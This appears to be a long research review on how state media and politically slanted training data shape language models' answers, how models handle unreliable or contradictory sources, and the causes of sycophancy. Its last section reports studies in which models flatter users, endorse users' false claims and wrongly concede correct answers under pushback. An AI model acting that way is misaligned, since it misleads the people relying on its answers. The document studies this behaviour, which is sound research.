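Where a government controls the press, most of the news takes one side. Language models learn from that news, so differences in press freedom between countries provide a natural experiment on the effects of one-sided training text. If models absorb the slant of their sources, they should favour a government more when answering in the language of a country with little press freedom. That result would show that one-sided text affects models, but not that balanced text produces critical judgement, because a model could absorb two slants as readily as one.

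### Tracing state media in a web crawl

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched for news scripted or curated by the Chinese state in CulturaX, a multilingual dataset of web text. They compared five-word sequences and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, so the overall figure understates how much state media a model is trained on for the subjects the state cares about most.

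*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share, 0.2%, in the Chinese part of FineWeb-2, another web dataset. Besides using a different dataset, Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Part of the gap may therefore be state news on other websites. If so, a model would be trained on the same official statement from many apparently separate sites, which is the copying problem from truth discovery.

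State media can also influence outlets that don't reprint whole articles. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when another Russian outlet used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet had, the state outlet's use of it was the cause in 24.2% of cases on average. For the radio station Echo of Moscow, the study's example of an independent outlet, the figure was 24.7%.

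Developers rarely disclose the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models for traces of state media. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models produced the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web text. The models had therefore probably trained on state media or copies of it.

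### Adding state media to a model

To test whether Chinese state-coordinated media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the added training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

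In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the original model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. It said that it was and that power lay with the central government. After the extra training, it said that China was a democratic country and that its socialist system was a form of democracy. The model had evidently learned the critical view from its broad pretraining, but it still adopted the official one.

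This is the study's best causal evidence, but it probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. They were the last text the model trained on, and the researchers warn that recently added text has more influence. Chen and colleagues' partisan fine-tuning data had a similar advantage because it also came last.

The experiment also can't show what effect balanced text would have had. That would have required comparison models, some trained on documents critical of the government and others on an even mixture.

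### One model, two languages

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English. In a blinded comparison, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. The difference also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea. It grew with model size, so there was no sign that larger models were less influenced by official accounts.

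A Chinese model might favour the Chinese government because of its training data or because of the law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require Chinese companies to restrict politically sensitive content. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's region affects the choice of training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules, and that outsiders struggle to separate these influences. ChatGPT and Claude come from American companies, and comparing each model's answers in two languages avoids differences between developers. However, a developer's post-training may work better in English than in Chinese, which could also explain differences between the answers.

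The researchers then compared 37 countries, each with one dominant language. The less free a country's media, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its rulers, compared with their answers in English. In countries with a free press, the two sets of answers differed little, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The models in the published article are now out of date, but the researchers repeated the analysis with newer ones and report that the findings held. The newer country comparison used GPT-5.5 and covered 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers.

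This part of the evidence is correlational, as Waight and colleagues say. Countries with restricted media may also have less text online or different habits when writing about leaders. English isn't a neutral baseline, because foreigners write much of the English text about a country like Turkmenistan. A gap between answers in the two languages shows that they differ in slant, but not which answers are more accurate.

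This result still poses a problem for the February essay. The models trained on a huge amount of contrasting text from many countries, including official and critical accounts of the same governments, yet a model can describe a government more favorably in one language than in another. Andreas's theory that models infer who is writing would explain this, since the language of a question is a strong clue to the likely author. The audits did not test whether the models would notice the discrepancy if shown both answers.

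### When independent outlets leave the crawl

Li and colleagues collected 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, a dataset they call WorldStateMedia. They took the articles from FineWeb, an English web dataset, and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2, so the collection reflects what models train on. "State media" includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. The State Media Monitor database rates government control of each outlet on seven levels, which they reduced to "controlled" and "independent".

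In some languages with little text online, state media supply a large part of it. The last column of this table is the product of the first two.

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled, % of state media pages | Controlled state media, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
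| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

A language with a high share of state-controlled outlets can still have news from more than one side, because those outlets can belong to governments that contradict each other. In 2025, for example, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, as state-controlled.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because pages from independent state media declined. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

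Li and colleagues trace the change to two events. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled, and in 2024 many publishers, mostly independent ones, stopped web crawlers from collecting their pages. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which slightly exaggerates the rise. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still climbs from 33% to 82%. These figures leave out private newspapers, so they are weak evidence about how balanced English news is overall. But they show that an unfiltered crawl can become more one-sided without any decision by the model's developer.

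A corpus with two opposing sources may also contain little disagreement on the same questions. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from controlled Russian and Ukrainian media and grouped them into topics. Their English data included 215,984 Russian articles and only 4,066 Ukrainian ones. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained statements only from the Russian side. Just 92 topics had at least ten statements from each side in the period before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and 55 did in the period after it.

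The overlap was much greater when each country's media wrote in their own language, with at least ten statements from each side on 197 of 247 topics. Russian outlets emphasised the bridge to Crimea, while Ukrainian ones wrote more about the peninsula's water supply and the Mejlis, a Crimean Tatar body. A developer who added both countries' English news to a corpus would therefore get much less contrasting material than they might expect from the list of sources. Both sides do address Crimea's status in English. Russian media wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, and Ukrainian media wrote that Russia had annexed it.

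### Retrieving one government's news or several

Some AI systems use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's prompt before it answers. Li and colleagues used retrieval to test how state media affects a model's answers when no training is involved. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked about each territory in several languages.

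In one version of the test, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian ones. In the other, the search covered outlets from every country that claimed the territory. Searching all of these countries' outlets made every model's answers more consistent across languages, both with English articles and with domestic-language ones. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between answers in the language of the country that controls a territory and answers in the languages of its rivals. That gap was largest when models read English articles from one country's outlets, and it exceeded 100% for two of the four models.

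However, the pooled search was the least accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. Agreement fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and state media search, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. When the models searched Wikipedia instead, agreement rose in seven of eight combinations.

The comparison with Wikipedia isn't entirely fair, because Wikipedia also supplied the correct answers. Some of the gain in consistency may also come simply from pooling the search, which lets questions in every language draw on the same articles. Even so, mixed sources reduced the effect of any one government without making the models better at reaching the accepted answer. All four models are now old, and newer ones may handle the conflict better.

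### The political slant of open datasets

Political slant can also enter training data without state control. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of open models whose training datasets don't overlap. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the two breaking ties.

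They also measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For a dataset, the score on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 30 documents support more welfare spending and ten oppose it, the score is 0.5. To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers asked them to respond to 239 political statements, each 2,160 times with varied wording and instructions.

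For each dataset, the table shows the number of left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the correlation between its scores and the model's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| Dataset and use | Left-leaning per right-leaning document | Model tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining | 1.77 | Olmo 3 base | 0.92 |
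| Dolmino 3, late pretraining | 1.66 | Olmo 3 base | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining | 2.27 | Falcon 2 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, pretraining | 2.55 | Pythia | 0.66 |
| Example answers, post-training | 6.28 | Olmo 3 after this stage | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs, post-training | 4.46 | Olmo 3 after this stage | 0.93 |

The correlation averaged 0.88 and was statistically significant for every model except Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data but was more lopsided. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, so post-training didn't create its slant.

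The correlations are less informative than they look, because each is based on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also have very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's positions would probably correlate well with Olmo's training data even though Falcon never trained on it. A stronger test would compare models whose datasets lean in opposite directions. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model is as partisan as its data, since a model with scores twice as extreme as the data's would still correlate perfectly. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish cause.

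The left-leaning majority is more certain. On human-labelled news articles, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the measured imbalance is more likely to be too small than too large. A separate check based only on news outlets' known leanings found an imbalance in the same direction.

The most relevant finding for the February essay may be that right-leaning documents made up 36% of the partisan documents in the sample from Dolma 3. The model was trained on plenty of text from both sides, but its answers still leaned left, as most of the partisan text did.

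In an earlier study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that models pick up the political biases of their pretraining text. According to Li and colleagues, those biases carried over into the detection of hate speech and misinformation. One-sided text may therefore affect what a model recognises as false, as well as the opinions it expresses.

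### Removing propaganda

Some developers respond to one-sided text by deleting it. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. They argue that Russian state-controlled media pollute the public web with propaganda and that language models then pass on the falsehoods. They first removed websites on blocklists of propaganda sources. The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material, so they decided to filter it by subject as well.

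They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by which words tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the documents. The estimates of state media's influence on other outlets suggest why blocklists alone wouldn't be enough.

This selection is meant to correct an imbalance, and the case for it is strongest for the language of a country where critics of the government can't publish freely, because keeping all the text preserves the censor's choices. But a filter that works by subject can't distinguish a government's supporters from its opponents. It would probably delete an exiled Russian journalist's article about the war along with the propaganda.

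The model would then have to answer many Russian-language questions about the war from what it had learned in other languages. It might be able to, since slant spread between languages in Waight and colleagues' experiment. Ukrainian text might be especially influential because both languages use Cyrillic. The model's answers could become more accurate, or just slanted differently.

Bergmanis and colleagues compared their base model with others on benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension and exam-style knowledge, none of which would reveal a political effect. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the deleted clusters and ask both versions, in Russian, about the war. The test should check their factual claims and whether each can explain the Russian government's position in terms its supporters would accept. The filtered model might do better on the facts and worse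 on the explanation, because it would have been trained on much less of what those supporters write.

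## How finished models judge sources and spot contradictions

Web corpora contain much disagreement even after filtering, so any large model has already had much of the exposure that the February essay recommends. Researchers can see what that exposure achieved by giving finished models unreliable or contradictory documents and checking how the models use them.

Testing a finished model can't show whether conflicting pages in its training data helped, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without them. A model that does well may not have needed those pages. If a model trained on millions of them still repeats fan fiction as fact, exposure wasn't enough, though the model might have done even worse without it.

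### Three tasks with untrustworthy documents

The SMeL test has a third task, in addition to the two described earlier (abstaining when the only source is untrustworthy and resolving contradictions). The model receives a reliable and an unreliable document with different facts about an invented agency, crime or disaster. It should write a factual summary that leaves out anything mentioned only in the unreliable document. Every document comes with a web address, and the prompt includes an instruction to discard less trustworthy sources.

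The table shows error rates in percent, averaged over three kinds of untrustworthy document: 4chan posts, fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial text.

| Model | Only an untrustworthy source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 17.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 93.4 | 16.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 97.4 | 3.5 | 31.2 |
| o3 | 99.7 | 6.1 | 47.9 |

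Most models used the better source when they had one, but almost always repeated a bad source when they had nothing else. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all of the models could correctly say which sources were better when asked separately.

The first task is a little unfair. The prompt allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so a model couldn't reply that fan fiction puts the budget at $9.5 billion. An instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources is also ambiguous when only one source is relevant. In the summary task, the model could attribute or omit a doubtful fact, but the error rates are still high.

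The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better on contradictions, but the steps didn't always help. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan fiction document was creative writing and needed corroboration, but still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in its summary that only the fan fiction mentioned. Size made little difference within a model family. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was rarely much better than the 4-billion version.

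The order of the documents affected some models, although order is not evidence of credibility. When an encyclopedia contradicted fan fiction, GPT-4o was about 19 percentage points more accurate if the encyclopedia came second, while Llama 3.3 70B was about 14 points more accurate if it came first. Order rarely mattered for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4o and Llama made errors in both orders, so order explains only some of their mistakes.

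All the models with published comparisons did worse on real news than on the invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles on the same subject from unreliable websites, and inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, mostly because it answered "I don't know". When asked to explain one such answer, it said the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it hadn't used this to choose between them. The researchers suggest that real articles are harder because reliable and unreliable ones are both written like news, which would mean the models had been relying partly on style.

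### Official sources and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues measured how much a source's name changes a model's answer. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. For a source that backs answer A, its influence is

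P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when no sources are named, and 65% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B, the agency has an advantage of 15 points. The researchers averaged this advantage over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, with government usually at the top. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking held when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which most models seldom chose even when they had no information about either source.

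The fine-tuning experiments suggest how such preferences could form, but a model can have them without judging sources well. The agencies and newspapers in this test were invented and had no record of accuracy, so the models could judge them only by type. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the ranking is correct, and they point out that special interests can capture institutions.

Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. In this experiment, a government agency contradicted social media users in three ways:

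- The same user's table appeared twice. All the models switched to the user's answer, with an average shift of 30.0 points.
- Two different users each had their own copy of the table. The average shift was 33.9 points.
- A single table named both users as its sources. The average shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still sided with the government.

So the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to whether a second source supported it. Truth discovery does roughly the opposite, because it counts a second independent source as evidence but not a source repeating itself. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have encountered it before.

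This is a problem for any system that searches the web, where the same state news report or rumour may appear on many sites. Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess each source and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Asking a model which sources it considers credible is a poor substitute for such tests. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when resolving a conflict. The main tests required an immediate answer. Reasoning models may be less vulnerable to repetition, since they did much better on the SMeL contradictions, but this study didn't test that.

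### Confidence when the evidence is mixed

A model that can't resolve a conflict could at least become less certain. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer questions and state their confidence after reading different kinds of evidence. "Mixed" evidence combined a true passage with contradictory versions of half its sentences. "Lucky" evidence supported the right answer with only a guess or a vague memory. The table gives the results for science questions, in percent.

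| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| True | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Mixed | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| False | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Lucky | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Unrelated | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

Mixed evidence had almost the same effect as true evidence. The models may have already known many of the answers and used that knowledge to pick out the true sentences. That would be sensible, but somebody who saw only the answer and a confidence of 94.5% wouldn't know that the passage contradicted itself. A model would also have no such prior knowledge of a town's traffic count.

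The researchers also compared evidence from a reputable source with an anonymous post, both containing the right answer. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable source but answered more accurately with the anonymous post. This shows that a source's reputation can raise stated confidence without improving accuracy, though it doesn't test whether a model can reject a false claim.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation close to the essay's argument, speculating that models get little practice with conflicting beliefs because filtered web pages and books mostly contain correct, well-justified information. They didn't change any training data to test this. Filtered text is also probably less consistent than their explanation suggests, since even Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality text, contradicts itself.

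### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in the English Wikipedia that conflict with other facts there. One table listed 1492 as the year the title Duke of Châtellerault was created for François de Bourbon-Montpensier. According to other passages, he was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515. An ordinary fact-checking program might find the table, mark the 1492 claim as supported and stop. It would have to keep searching to find the contradiction.

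The CLAIRE system uses a language model that alternates between searching Wikipedia and comparing what it finds with the fact it is checking. It also looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to tell apart people or places with the same name. It then gives the fact a score from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent).

CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE may have missed some. In FEVEROUS, a widely used set of claims for testing fact-checkers, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported were also contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. A model that marked those claims as false might have good evidence and still lose points.

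A developer who trained only on encyclopedic text would therefore still include many contradictory answers, but most of them look like editing mistakes. Of the 331 contradictions in the researchers' larger collection, 54.7% were numerical, and many of those involved numbers that differed by one, such as dates a year apart. Such text would give a model practice with scattered errors but not with organised propaganda.

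That collection, WikiCollide, contains 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Running on GPT-4o, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, while calling every fact consistent would have been correct for 59.0%. CLAIRE's AUROC was 75.1%, which means it gave a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one about three quarters of the time. A simpler system that searched once and judged all the evidence together had an AUROC of 73.0%.

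These facts were harder than average because the researchers had selected ones for which a search found possible contradictions. But the annotators could see CLAIRE's findings when they labelled the facts, which may have favoured CLAIRE.

Many of the errors came from missing context. The systems confused people with the same name, compared figures from different years, and treated rounding as disagreement. They sometimes counted two people's different beliefs as a contradiction, but "Alice believes the Earth is flat" and "Bob believes the Earth is round" can both be true. A model needs to recognise this to spot inconsistencies and to represent viewpoints.

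CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their own choice of tools, such as search engines and chatbots. The test articles all contained several known inconsistencies, so the gain might be smaller in everyday editing.

### Contradictions in a model's memory

A model trained on both versions of the Châtellerault story might retain both dates. Augenstein (2025) calls this an intra-memory conflict in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Contradictory versions of a fact in the training data can make a model's answers unstable, even when its prompt contains no documents.

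Researchers can measure the instability with semantic entropy. They sample many answers to one question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If a model says 1492 half the time and 1515 the other half, H is one bit. If it always says 1515, H is zero however much the wording varies.

Augenstein's group built DynamicQA, a dataset with three kinds of fact. Static facts have one permanent answer, temporal facts change over time, and disputable facts depend on the viewpoint. The group gave models documents with altered answers and measured how far the models' answers moved. The documents shifted answers about static facts more easily than answers about facts that change. A fact's changeability was a better predictor of these shifts than the popularity of its subject, the property Jeripity Venkata's experiments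 relied on.

This is mostly backwards. A model should resist a document that gives a new birthplace for Napoleon, but it should usually accept a recent one that names a new prime minister. Resistance makes more sense for disputed questions, which a single document shouldn't settle.

The finding is indirect evidence against the idea that training on contrasting viewpoints makes a model more open to correction, because training documents are most likely to disagree about temporal and disputable facts. It is only indirect because these facts also differ from static ones in other ways, and nobody varied how often the training documents disagreed.

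Augenstein also warns against relying too much on artificial tests. Documents conflicted with a model's memory less often in a collection of real search results than in synthetic datasets, and models were less likely to reject the documents they received.

### Finding a conflict and writing about it

More recent models detect contradictions well when the job is split into small steps. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer into short claims and compares each claim with one document at a time. Another model decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

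They tested this on 2,293 examples from existing datasets, which included planted falsehoods, ambiguous names and differences of opinion. Gemini-3.5-Flash identified 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 97.7% of the examples without one. Its true accuracy may be higher, because 28 of the 50 errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or outdated labels in the datasets. Liu and colleagues note that giving a model all the documents at once is faster than checking them one at a time but often less accurate, because the model tends to merge or overlook contradictory details.

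Models did worse when they had to write about a conflict. The researchers had three models write short reports on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, using documents that disagreed. The table shows the average percentage of claims in the reports that some documents supported and others opposed. Lower is better, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so documents from both sides should support a claim that covers both views.

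| Model | Ordinary request | Asked to be cautious | Detailed rules on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

About half the claims gave only one side of a dispute in the sources, and asking the models for balance barely changed this. But the score can penalise a fair report. If a model writes that one designer recommends infinite scrolling and another advises against it, the procedure may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules didn't help more, and they call the results suggestive. The two GPT models are also small versions, so the largest models of 2026 might write more balanced reports.

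### Explicit teaching compared with exposure

If exposure leaves a model able to notice a conflict but unlikely to act on it, pointing out the conflict may help. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model answered each question using ten search results, used the procedure above to check its answer for conflicts, and answered again with the conflicts listed in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the middle column, the model received only an instruction to pay attention to the evidence.

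| Model | Search results only | Instruction | Conflicts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

On the questions where Gemini found a conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made only 5 of 171 right ones wrong. The same model found the conflicts and answered the questions, so it already had the necessary information and ability but didn't use them by default. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, which the models given only an instruction don't seem to have had.

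Listing the conflicts between documents doesn't show a model which side is right. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to rate the documents' trustworthiness before answering again raised its score only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

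Developers can instead supply the judgement from outside the model. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues used claims that professional fact-checkers had already settled. One was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. A search returned a report from Iran's Mehr News Agency that supported the claim and a BBC article in which Pogba called such reports fake.

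The researchers obtained a credibility rating or a short background description for each outlet, mostly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and used it at one of three points:

- During the search, they removed documents from outlets with low credibility.
- When choosing which passages to show the model, they ranked each one by its relevance plus β times its credibility, where β sets how much credibility counts.
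- When the model answered, they put the description of the outlet beside each passage.

Ge and colleagues report that models resolved the conflicts significantly better when they used credibility information effectively. Here the model doesn't need to have learned an outlet's reputation during training, because someone else has already assessed it. Descriptions of the sources also keep both sides available, whereas removing documents may improve factual answers but loses the viewpoints those documents contain.

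People found these judgements hard too. Of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable, the study's human annotators rated 69.8% as trustworthy. So a developer who trains a model on credibility labels needs to choose the labellers carefully.

Schuster and colleagues did change a model's weights, and they tested it on new material. They wanted Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a student to minimise

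0.2 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition).

The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary conflicts. The second trains the student to respond to prompts containing a repeated table as the teacher would without the repetition. The training set had 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals about 12 fictional subjects. The test used 361 other subjects and two types of source not seen in training, government agencies and social media users.

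The table shows the average results of seven training runs, in percentage points. The repetition effect is how far repeating the other side's claim moved the model away from the government's answer.

| Government against | Repetition effect, before | Repetition effect, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No named source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
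| Social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

A small amount of targeted training therefore removed almost four fifths of a weakness that remained after ordinary training on web text, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. The "after" results also include a prompt that asks the model to consider credibility, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers tested the method on only one small model and on tidy tables, and they don't know whether it would work on ordinary web pages.

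The student copies the teacher's existing preferences, so the method doesn't teach a model which sources are reliable. If the teacher had favoured rumours over court records, the student would learn to do the same. The method also can't show that exposure to conflicting text is unnecessary, because Gemma had already been through ordinary pretraining.

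## Sycophancy and its causes

A user who gives an opinion while asking a question is also a source, and language models often give that opinion too much weight. The February essay's complaint that models trained on narrow text can only parrot could describe either sycophancy, where a model repeats whatever the current user believes even when this makes its answer less accurate, or a fixed worldview, where it repeats the same opinions to everyone.

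Suppose a socialist and a free-market conservative each describe their politics to a language model, then ask whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A sycophantic model answers yes to the socialist and no to the conservative. A model that has absorbed a left-wing slant from its sources answers yes to both. Someone who tested only the socialist's prompt couldn't tell the two models apart.

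Narrow training data should produce a fixed worldview and, if anything, make political sycophancy harder, because a model trained only on socialist writing couldn't predict what a conservative wants to hear. If models infer who is writing, as Andreas argues, varied text may even encourage sycophancy, because a document that opens with a conservative describing himself usually continues with conservative opinions.

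### Measuring agreement

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) introduced an early test of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. A user gives a short biography that includes some opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language-technology research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. With equal numbers of users on each side, a model with a fixed worldview would score 50%, and one that always agreed with the user would score 100%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, writing that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user and that learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency.

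Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on more realistic tasks:

- The assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.
- After an assistant answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
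- Users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
- Users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They generated 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and tested 14 models on them, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average across models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0%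 when the user seemed open to it.

Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, as one would expect if the models were matching the particular user. These rates don't estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the users are fictional and the messages were meant to be difficult. But all 14 models come from large developers and were presumably trained on broad collections of text, so broad training is no guarantee against sycophancy.

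### How human preferences can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate answers more highly when those answers agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this would make a model more sycophantic. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. After ideal preference training, the odds of agreement are

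new odds = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers).

Here r is an answer's reward, and β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. The averages are over answers that the original model would write. Sycophancy rises if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model initially agrees 20% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, and the answers in each group are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is about 7.4, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.86 and the model agrees 65% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, agreement would have fallen to about 3%.

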